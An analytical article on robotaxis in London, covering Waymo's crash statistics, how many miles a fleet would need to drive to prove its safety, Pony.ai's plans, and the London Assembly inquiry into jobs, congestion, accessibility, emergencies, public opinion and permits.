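Waymo's safety comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but leaves out those in which nothing touches the Waymo, because American police records also leave out untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi stopped in a narrow street in Whitechapel and a bus pulling out to pass it hit a cyclist, the robotaxi would not appear in the comparison. The same rule applies to human drivers, so the comparison is fair if both kinds of car cause such crashes equally often, but not if robotaxis cause more of them by hesitating more than people do.

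Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing sceptic, cycled past a self-driving car stuck on a one-way street in London. He thought it had stopped because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. He considers avoiding collisions too narrow a definition of safety. He also argues that passengers who switch from public transport to robotaxis will be at greater risk, even if robotaxis are safer than other cars.

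Waymo replies on its page that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% before robotaxis caused more crashes than they prevented, but the arithmetic is wrong. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they could drive more than five times as far as the cars they replace before the number of crashes rose. But this applies only to passengers who would otherwise have gone by car. A robotaxi trip that replaces a Tube journey adds a small risk, because the Tube journey would have carried almost none.

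The two effects balance when about 18% of robotaxi miles, including empty ones, replace miles that people would have driven. Above that share, injury crashes fall. Uber's passengers in London would mostly have taken another Uber, so robotaxis would probably reduce injury crashes at first. Cheap robotaxis that drew many people off buses could change that. This assumes that the American reduction would hold in London.

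### How many miles it would take to prove

A fleet can test the question directly by driving in Britain. Suppose its cars cover *n* miles and nobody dies. If the true death rate were *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths would be e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 3/*n*.

TRL (2026), a British transport research company, summarised the final official figures for 2025 as 1,538 deaths, or four per billion vehicle miles in whole numbers. The latest official rate given to a decimal place is 4.6 per billion for the year to June 2025, from the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates*. A fleet would have to drive about 652 million miles without a death to bring 3/*n* down to 4.6 per billion, or 750 million to bring it down to exactly four.

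The table converts these distances into years, again assuming each car drives 150 kilometres (93 miles) a day. Fifteen cars is the size of Wayve's licensed fleet, 400 is a fifth of the Uber and Pony.ai target for Europe, and 2,000 is the full target. The combined rate for deaths and serious injuries is 87 people per billion miles, from the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* for 2024. For injury collisions, the table uses the earlier figure of one every five million kilometres (3.1 million miles).

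| What must not happen | Miles needed | 15 cars | 400 cars | 2,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A death | 652 million | 1,280 years | 48 years | 9.6 years |
| A death or serious injury | 34 million | 68 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| A collision with any injury | 9.3 million | 18 years | 8 months | 7 weeks |

London's present fleet cannot settle the question of deaths in anyone's lifetime, even if each car drove much more. The London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* puts Waymo's fleet at more than 3,000 cars. That fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, about twice as far per car as the table assumes. At that pace, 15 cars would still need over 600 years.

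Waymo has not driven far enough either to show that its death rate is below Britain's, and it does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. Even if nobody had died in its 271.3 million miles, the upper limit would be about 11 deaths per billion miles, more than double the British rate. Companies also cannot assume that they will have no deaths. Reports from all companies since 2021 include two deaths and 218 injury crashes, according to an undated analysis from the California State Assembly. A single death would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance needed to just over a billion miles.

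A good system could also easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 652 million miles without a death, and a fleet that was 80% safer would still fail almost half the time.

So it makes more sense to count injury collisions and expect a few. Suppose a fleet has two injury collisions in 31 million miles, a distance over which average drivers would have ten. The 95% upper limit on the fleet's true average over that distance is 6.3, which is still below ten. Two thousand cars would drive that far in under six months, 400 in a little over two years, and 15 in about 60 years.

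Injury collision rates are an imperfect guide to death rates, because a system could avoid most minor collisions and still, very rarely, fail to detect a person lying in the road. But Waymo's reductions are at least as large for serious injuries as for minor ones, which is some reassurance that its software doesn't prevent minor crashes while causing more serious ones. Pony.ai would have to show the same for its own cars.

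The British rates above also count each collision once, however many vehicles it involves, whereas a robotaxi company would count every collision involving one of its cars. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, according to Waymo, so a direct comparison would make a robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous as it is. TfL and the newspapers will need to allow for this difference when the first London figures appear.

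### From Waymo to Pony.ai

Waymo's results show that a car with lidar, cameras, radar and a detailed map can be much safer than an average driver. Pony.ai's Gen-7 is the same sort of machine, which makes it more plausible that Pony.ai can do the same. The results don't show that it has, because most of the safety comes from software that the two companies wrote separately.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, is the clearest evidence that Waymo's safety record can be a poor guide to another company's. It ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, with similar sensors and maps. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business.

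IIHS could not judge the other companies' safety because it had no mileage for them and so couldn't calculate crash rates. Its researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Amazon's Zoox and 10 involving all the rest, counting journeys with and without a safety driver.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crash that automated cars and human drivers have. If a company's cars avoid junction crashes especially well, these should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. An outsider could do this for Pony.ai with only a list of its collisions. However, the method cannot detect a system that is equally bad at everything, because that system's mix of crashes would look normal.

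Pony.ai's cars have driven 40 million kilometres (about 25 million miles) without a driver, almost exactly the distance covered by Swiss Re's second study of Waymo. If Pony.ai's cars were as safe as Waymo's, a similar study in China would probably show a clear result. Pony.ai's insurers presumably have the claims data already, and the discount they give on its premiums suggests the result would be favourable. It is a little odd that the company hasn't published such a study.

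### From American cities to London

Waymo's advantage has held up in five quite different areas, with reductions in injury crashes ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, the densest of the five and the most like London. If the benefit depended on wide, empty suburban roads, San Francisco should have had the smallest reduction.

Early results from a new city can mislead, however. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) noted that IIHS found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, based on a small sample. Waymo's page now covers 21 million miles there and shows 84% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. London's crash figures will probably be similarly unreliable in the first year or two, and could make robotaxis look safer or more dangerous than they are.

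Compared with America, London will have more pedestrians and cyclists among the injured and fewer collisions at big crossroads. This may have little effect on the overall reduction. Suppose 25% of injury collisions in London involve a pedestrian, 20% a cyclist and 20% a motorcyclist, and the rest divide equally between rear-end crashes and other kinds. Applying Waymo's reduction for each type (93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists, 48% for rear-end crashes and about 95% for the others) gives 82% overall, the same as in America. The result depends much more on whether the reduction for each type holds in London. A system that has learned how cyclists behave in Phoenix may do worse among dozens of cyclists waiting at a red light on a London commuter route.

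The human drivers used for comparison also differ. Roughly 12 people die per billion vehicle miles in the United States, against 4.6 in Britain. Waymo's 82% reduction is measured against a high American baseline, so a car with the same crash rate in Britain would show a smaller reduction.

The percentage gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers in America is unlikely to be the same in London. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while British police record about 0.32 collisions per million. Counting vehicles instead of collisions, and assuming that British police miss injury crashes as often as American police do, raises the British figure to about 0.85. Waymo's rate is only about a fifth lower than this rough estimate. The British average includes motorways and quiet country roads, so London's rate is higher and the real gap would be wider. Slower London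 traffic should also bring down Waymo's rate.

The Assembly committee was "unconvinced" that the American results would necessarily translate to London's complex road network. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it does not show that the cars would do worse than people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses the same uncertainty, which insurers face whenever a fleet moves to a new area. In credibility weighting, a standard method in insurance, the insurer starts from the best available estimate and gives the fleet's own local record more weight as it drives more miles there. For Waymo in London, the starting estimate would be encouraging. Pony.ai's would be much vaguer, because it would have to be extrapolated both from one company to another and from one country to another.

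### What Pony.ai would have to publish

Waymo's downloads are a good model. They give the miles driven in each area, a list of crashes with the regulator's reference numbers, comparisons with human drivers, and the distribution of the miles across each city. For Pony.ai, an outsider would need at least:

- driverless distance by city and month, separate from supervised driving and from the lorries
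- every collision in the same places, with the date, the location, the worst injury, whether an airbag opened and whether anyone was in the car
- where in each city the cars drive, so that the benchmark can come from the same streets
- the software version involved, since an old record may describe a system no longer in use
- for supervised driving in London, every takeover, the reason for it, and what a simulation suggests would have happened otherwise

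Benchmark crash rates for human drivers would be harder to find for China than for London. British police collision records are public and give the location of each crash, and the government publishes traffic counts for many roads. A researcher could build a benchmark for the streets between King's Cross and Whitechapel before Pony.ai starts driving there.

Pony.ai could publish its crash counts before it has a large fleet. Waymo (2025) published counts for Atlanta and Mountain View, zero in one city and two in the other, when its mileage there was still too small for a comparison. The operator of a British driverless pilot will have to report every collision to officials within 24 hours, so a record will exist even if Pony.ai doesn't publish it.

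## The London inquiry: jobs, traffic, access and local control

The London Assembly Transport Committee, whose elected members scrutinise the mayor's transport policy, spent the summer of 2026 investigating how robotaxis would affect safety, drivers' jobs, traffic, disabled passengers and the emergency services in London. It published its report on 12 October, four days after Pony.ai announced its London plan. The accompanying press release, the London Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026), is named after the dispute between the Department for Transport and Transport for London over who should be in charge. According to Wright, the committee had not yet heard enough evidence "to persuade it that London should welcome autonomous passenger services".

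### How the committee gathered evidence

The London Assembly Transport Committee opened the inquiry in May with a request for written submissions, its *Call for evidence* (2026). It held its first hearing on 9 June (London Assembly, *The rise of Robotaxis in London*, 2026), then questioned Wayve, Waymo and Freenow later that month and TfL officials on 14 July. It also heard from the taxi and private hire trades, the Department for Transport, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo, according to the London Assembly. Pony.ai had not yet announced its plan, so the hearings were about other companies' cars.

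Hearings are a good way to learn about problems that companies don't advertise. If an ambulance crew has waited behind a stopped robotaxi, its testimony shows that this can happen, but not how often or whether vans cause the same delay more frequently. Most of the witnesses also had an interest in the outcome, since drivers could lose work to the operators, so it matters whether their claims can be checked against other evidence.

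The committee can only make recommendations. Its conclusion puts the burden of proof on the companies, which is reasonable for a new service on public streets, but the committee did not find that robotaxis would harm London.

### How much work a fleet could replace

London has roughly 17,000 licensed taxi drivers, who drive black cabs, and somewhat more than 100,000 licensed private hire drivers, many of whom work part-time. The drivers' union IWGB gives figures of 100,000 drivers for London and 300,000 for the whole country in its petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026). GB News' *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns* puts the national total for taxi and private hire drivers at more than 380,000. The petition also warns that "100,000s of jobs" would be destroyed, which is more than all the private hire jobs in London and could only be true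 if robotaxis spread across the country.

Russell, the committee's chair, wrote in its report that private hire drivers were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". Their fear is understandable, since many have borrowed money to buy a car or rent one by the week. The number of jobs at risk depends on how many robotaxis come to London and how busy they are.

If a private hire driver completes 1.5 trips per hour on the app and works 40 hours a week, a robotaxi making 15 trips a day, as in the earlier example, would do ten hours of that driver's work each day. That is 70 hours a week, compared with the driver's 40. Waymo's cars are busier. The London Assembly cites about 500,000 paid rides a week from just over 3,000 cars, or about 24 trips per car per day.

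| Robotaxis | Drivers' hours replaced per week (15 trips a day) | Full-time drivers (15 trips a day) | Full-time drivers (24 trips a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,050 | 26 | 42 |
| 400 | 28,000 | 700 | 1,120 |
| 2,000 | 140,000 | 3,500 | 5,600 |
| 10,000 | 700,000 | 17,500 | 28,000 |

A fleet of 400 would therefore replace the work of about 1% of London's private hire drivers. Drivers would actually lose less work than this, because some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

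The fleet would also create some jobs. With just over six posts per 100 cars filled day and night, as assumed earlier, 400 cars would need about 106 full-time employees. With 20 posts per 100 cars, they would need about 336. So at 15 trips a day, roughly two to seven drivers' jobs would be lost for each new one, and a driver from Newham would not necessarily get a job in the operations centre.

Drivers' earnings would probably fall before anyone left the trade. If Uber's 45,000 London drivers average 25 hours a week, about 800 robotaxis could take 5% of their trips. A driver who collects £800 a week in fares and spends £350 on the car would then lose £40 a week, or about 9% of the £450 he keeps, because his car rental and insurance would stay the same.

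Waymo provided about a quarter of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco, according to unofficial estimates from 2025. On the same assumptions, it would take about 4,000 cars to provide a quarter of Uber's trips in London, twice the number that Uber and Pony.ai plan for all of Europe. Pony.ai's cars alone do not threaten the work of most London drivers in the next few years, but several companies expanding for a decade could.

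### The 38,000 new jobs, and help for drivers

Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, has said that self-driving vehicles will create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. Wolmar complained that she did not explain how, and dismissed the source as "some hapless consultancy report".

The number appears to come from a market forecast that the Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, prepared in about 2020. The forecast covered self-driving vehicles of all kinds, including private cars, and assumed that Britain would win a share of a very large world market. The jobs are mostly in making vehicles and developing their technology. The total does not appear to subtract jobs lost by drivers, and it is little help in judging the effect of robotaxis in London on jobs. Pony.ai would contribute few of the forecast jobs because it builds its cars in China and has most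 of its engineers there.

The committee asked TfL to seek a fair, funded transition for private hire drivers. The plan would include retraining and moving drivers into other work, according to EconoTimes. The GMB union, which represents drivers, welcomed this in *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, but wants the planning to start before any driverless service does. That timing makes sense because a driver deciding whether to take out a five-year car loan needs to know the plan now.

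Mayor Sadiq Khan has been less specific. In November 2025 he promised to work with the taxi trade and unions to minimise the effect on jobs, according to TaxiPoint's *Mayor of London pledges to work with taxi trade*. TaxiPoint reported that in a later answer he called the scale and timing uncertain and referred to TfL's existing action plan for taxis and private hire. The committee had already found that plan inadequate in the London Assembly's *Cap vehicle numbers to support taxi and private hire industry* (2025).

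Help for displaced drivers would also need funding. A levy of £1 a trip on 400 cars would raise about £2.2 million a year, or about £3,100 for each of the 700 full-time drivers the cars might replace. That would pay for a short course, but not for months without income. The levy would also take half of the £2 a trip left for the owner and Pony.ai in the earlier example, so a larger one could easily make the service unprofitable.

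### Empty cars and extra traffic

A robotaxi drives without passengers on the way to a pickup, between bookings, and to and from the depot. Human drivers do this too, but they have reasons to limit it because they get tired, want breaks and pay for their own electricity or fuel. A robotaxi circling at 12 kilometres an hour might cost its owner £1.70 an hour in electricity and wear, while parking in central London often costs more than £5 an hour. London's congestion charge does not discourage circling because it is a flat daily fee, however far a car drives.

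Suppose the average passenger travels six kilometres and the car drives four more empty. Fifteen trips then add up to the 150 kilometres a day assumed earlier. How much of this is extra traffic depends on what the passengers would have done otherwise:

- A trip that replaces an ordinary Uber adds nothing, if the Uber would have driven just as far empty.
- One that replaces a journey in the passenger's own car adds the four empty kilometres.
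- One that replaces a bus or Tube journey adds all ten, because the bus or train still runs.

If 60 of every 100 robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a minicab or taxi, 10 would have used their own cars, and 30 would have taken public transport, walked or stayed at home, about a third of the distance robotaxis drive is extra traffic.

Vehicles in London drive roughly 90 million kilometres a day. On these assumptions, 400 robotaxis would increase that by about 0.02%, and 10,000 by about 0.6%. The mayor aims to cut traffic by 10% to 15%, so robotaxis would make his target slightly harder to meet but would not determine whether he meets it. The effect would be larger on some streets, especially around stations and in the West End, where most bookings would probably be.

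His other target is for 80% of trips to be on foot, by cycle or by public transport, up from a little under two thirds now. Two thousand robotaxis would make 30,000 trips a day, which could barely change that share because people in London make about 26 million. Price would matter more in the long run. Few passengers would pay £12 for a trip that costs them less than £2 by bus, but four friends on a night bus might well share a £9 robotaxi.

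Distance is an incomplete measure of congestion because one car stopped in a lane can delay dozens of others. Tumlin told the committee about this problem in San Francisco, and Wolmar thinks London will be worse. He expects, for example, that a cautious car "will simply never get through" the crowds crossing the road outside Holborn station. Wayve's cars have coped with Westminster, so "never" is probably too strong, but the wait could still be long enough to delay buses.

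Researchers have little measured evidence of how robotaxis affect congestion, but they have some for ordinary ride-hailing. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues estimated in 2019 that weekday traffic delay in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen by only 22% without Uber and Lyft. Those services had brought thousands of cars into a city with about a tenth of London's population. They offered low, subsidised fares, as robotaxis may also do at first.

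In 2015 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, modelled Lisbon with every car and bus journey moved to self-driving taxis. Total distance driven rose by 6% if passengers shared the taxis and the metro kept running, and by 89% if they travelled separately and the metro closed. Both cases needed far fewer cars than Lisbon had. Nobody is proposing such a complete switch for London, but the results show how much the effect on traffic depends on sharing rides and keeping good public transport. Uber and Pony.ai have not mentioned shared rides in their London plan.

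Thomas Ableman, a former strategy director at TfL, told the committee that safety was getting too much attention compared with other important questions, according to *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* (Visavadia, 2026). He also warned that driverless taxis could increase delays (CILT, *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*, 2026). The committee reached a similar view and wants London to start from its transport problems, then consider whether the technology could solve them. For example, a minibus linking homes in outer London with a station would serve the mayor's targets better than another car in Soho. Oslo's public transport authority has tested automated vehicles as part of its own network.

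On 3 December, the London Assembly called on the mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). The proposal would not stop Pony.ai, but the company could eventually have to compete for public contracts as well as passengers.

The committee also wants compulsory monitoring of empty miles. This is one of its most practical recommendations, because robotaxis already record where they go and whether anyone is on board. Operators could report the share of miles driven empty for each borough and hour at little cost. TfL could then check the four kilometres assumed here, since the true figure might be two or eight.

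### Passengers who need a driver's help

The London Assembly Transport Committee found that the cars now on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible. Most private hire cars are not either, but every black cab has to be. Replacing ordinary Ubers with robotaxis therefore does not make travel harder for wheelchair users, but robotaxis could do so if they took enough business from black cabs to put them out of service.

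A passenger who can move from a wheelchair to a car seat could use any of Pony.ai's Gen-7 models, but somebody has to fold the chair and put it in the boot. Drivers now do this, and the law requires them to give disabled passengers reasonable help. They also find blind passengers on a crowded pavement, or ring the doorbell for someone who is unsteady. A passenger on crutches may be able to unlock a robotaxi with a phone but not reach it if it stops across the road.

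In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), disabled campaigners raised these problems and called the technology a distraction from making public transport accessible. A lift at a Tube station helps people who can't afford a £12 ride. But private investors are paying for most robotaxi development, and that money probably wouldn't otherwise go into lifts.

Robotaxis could help some disabled passengers. Drivers sometimes illegally refuse to take guide dogs, and a robotaxi has no driver to refuse them. People who find conversation stressful may also prefer to ride without a driver. But only passengers who can get in and out of the car alone would benefit in these ways.

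In American cities, Waymo lets passengers use its app to book a wheelchair-accessible vehicle with a human driver. Uber could do the same in London, where its app already offers black cabs. This would work well while there are plenty of drivers. But if robotaxis eventually halved the number of drivers, a wheelchair user might wait 40 minutes while everyone else waited five. In its early talks with applicants, TfL could insist on a plan to keep waiting times similar for wheelchair users and other passengers.

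In Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*, 70.2% of adults said robotaxis must be fully accessible, with features such as ramps and audio and visual navigation, and 11.5% considered this unimportant. The question apparently did not ask people to weigh accessibility against higher fares, so it was easy to support.

### Assaults, illness and the emergency services

Russell wrote that the committee "did not hear convincing proposals" for protecting passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. Removing the driver eliminates assaults by drivers, a serious fear for some women travelling alone at night, but it also removes someone who might drive the passenger away from an attacker. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car to harass the woman inside. The car stopped for them, as it would for any pedestrian, and she had to wait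 until they left.

If a passenger collapsed near Angel, 15 minutes before reaching Whitechapel, a human driver would probably notice within a minute or two. In a robotaxi, the cabin cameras might detect that he had slumped over, and software could alert the operations centre. Staff would speak to him through the car, get no answer and call an ambulance. But if the software classified him as asleep, nobody might notice until he failed to get out, because an assistant covering 30 cars cannot watch all of them continuously. If he had suffered a cardiac arrest, he would very likely die after 15 minutes without resuscitation, since each minute of delay sharply reduces the chance of survival.

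Coercion is harder to detect. TfL tests private hire drivers on safeguarding, and a driver may realise that a frightened teenager does not want to go where an older man is taking her. Cameras and booking records would help the police afterwards, but the software is unlikely to recognise the situation, and passengers may not want staff to watch every journey.

Companies have practical answers to some of this. Waymo's staff, for example, can talk to passengers through the car. techUK drew on its members' operating experience to argue that London could trust the technology. It would be more useful to know how long staff take to notice that a passenger has collapsed. The partners could test this with an actor in the back seat of a parked Gen-7 car, before putting any passengers at risk.

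The committee also heard about "disjointed interactions with emergency services". Wolmar mentions an incident involving ambulances in London, but gives no details. A robotaxi may need to follow hand signals from a police officer closing a road. It may also stop where firefighters want to put a hose, with no driver they can ask to move it.

The difficulty grows with the number of companies. If Wayve, Waymo, Baidu and Pony.ai each had their own phone number, door release and way of immobilising a car, a fire crew would have to remember four sets of instructions. The committee wants better liaison between the operators, the police and other emergency services. A single emergency number for all robotaxis, with a limit on how long callers wait for a person to answer, would be a sensible first step and would cost each company very little.

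### What Londoners think

The best poll is YouGov's online survey of 1,053 adults in London, conducted from 12 to 19 June 2026. The committee commissioned it (London Assembly, *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs*, 2026). YouGov told respondents that autonomous passenger vehicles, "also known as driverless taxis or robotaxis", were self-driving cars operated for a ridesharing company, then asked whether "in principle" they supported or opposed the cars' use in London.

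GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) found 42% against and 29% in favour, with the rest neutral or unsure. The margin of error for a sample this size is about three percentage points, so opponents almost certainly outnumbered supporters. They also felt more strongly, with 23% strongly opposed and only 7% strongly in favour.

When respondents could choose up to three concerns, 48% picked the car's ability to respond to unexpected situations, 41% road danger and 39% technical failure. A quarter chose job losses, and only 6% chose congestion, which has dominated much of the expert debate. Londoners may think congestion could hardly get worse, or they may fear a crash more than a delay. Either way, good safety figures from London would address the public's main concerns more directly than a traffic plan.

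Just 17% trusted the companies to collect and analyse their personal data, though only 7% chose privacy as one of their main concerns. The poll did not mention Chinese companies, so it does not measure how Londoners would feel about Pony.ai.

The car data company HPI found less trust in a survey of more than 2,000 British adults, which the London Assembly cites. Among Londoners, 79% said they would not trust a driverless car or feel comfortable travelling in one, and 21% said they would. Londoners were still more trusting than people in any other region. The London figures add up to 100%, so people who were unsure may have had to choose. If London's share of the sample matched its share of the population, only about 270 Londoners were surveyed.

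Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* reports similarly mixed feelings in several European cities outside Britain. Clean Cities campaigns for less car traffic, so outright opposition would have suited it better than ambivalence.

Uber and Pony.ai can still fill their cars without persuading most Londoners. In the YouGov poll, 29% said they were likely to use a robotaxi, which would be about two million adults. A fleet of 400 cars, each making 15 trips a day, would provide 2.2 million trips a year, or roughly one for each of those adults. People tend to overstate or understate how they would use something they have never tried, and opinion may have shifted since the poll, which YouGov ran almost three months before Uber's rides with Wayve began. But the mayor answers to all voters, including cyclists who would share the road with robotaxis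 and never ride in one.

### Permits, caps and who should control them

The committee wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes once the full 2024 Act takes effect. It considers the current consent system suitable only for small early trials.

Khan is also asking ministers for more power. On 1 November EconoTimes, citing the Guardian, reported that he had raised the possibility of capping robotaxi numbers because of congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. He did not propose a number. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, went further and told GMB London that London "must not be afraid to say no to robocabs". IWGB wants Khan to stop robotaxis altogether.

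In June the government still intended to keep permits under national control. Its case for a single safety standard is good for judging software, but less persuasive for deciding how many cars should wait outside King's Cross, because TfL and the boroughs know the streets better. National agencies could certify the car while TfL licenses the service. Wright expects the case for local control to appeal to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who brought buses back under public control as mayor of Greater Manchester. By early December there was no sign that Burnham had accepted it.

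Business groups are more worried about delay. techUK called for services to be approved in London. BusinessLDN (2026), which represents large employers in the capital, asked for "a clear route to market" and argued that self-driving cars could improve connections and productivity if London integrated them carefully. In its written evidence, BusinessLDN listed "the issuing of permits" among the roles of the mayor and TfL. The committee wants them to have that role, but the law does not give it to them. Small fleet partners may also misunderstand who issues permits.

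Waymo has adopted a conciliatory tone, describing itself in its "Vision for London" as "ready to work with London to earn its consent". Operators have good reason to be polite to TfL while it writes its guidance, but being polite does not commit them to accepting a cap.

A cap on robotaxis would be easier to enforce than one on private hire cars. Private hire drivers licensed elsewhere can legally take pre-booked work in London, so a limit on London licences would push some drivers to register outside the city. A driverless service needs consent for the area where it carries passengers, so it could not avoid a cap this way. But London has more than 90,000 private hire cars, and limiting robotaxis to 1,000 without also limiting those cars would do very little for congestion.

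Capping the number of cars is also a crude way to limit traffic. An operator allowed only 250 cars would keep them on the road for as many hours as possible, and one car driving 300 kilometres a day adds as much traffic as two driving 150 each. Limiting how far cars drive without passengers, or charging for each empty kilometre in the busiest areas, would suit the aim better and reward operators that position their cars well. There is a stronger case for a cap to protect jobs, since it would give drivers more time to adjust, and for one during the first year or two, when nobody knows how the cars will behave in large groups.

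How TfL divided a cap could matter as much to Pony.ai as the cap's size. If each developer received an equal share of 1,000 cars, Pony.ai could have 250. If each booking app received a share, Uber would have to divide one allocation between Pony.ai and Wayve. At £30 per car per day, as in the earlier example, 250 cars would leave only about £2.7 million a year for their owner and Pony.ai to split. An early cap could therefore make London too small a market to repay the cost of entering it, while a permit that allowed gradual growth would give the partners more reason to start.
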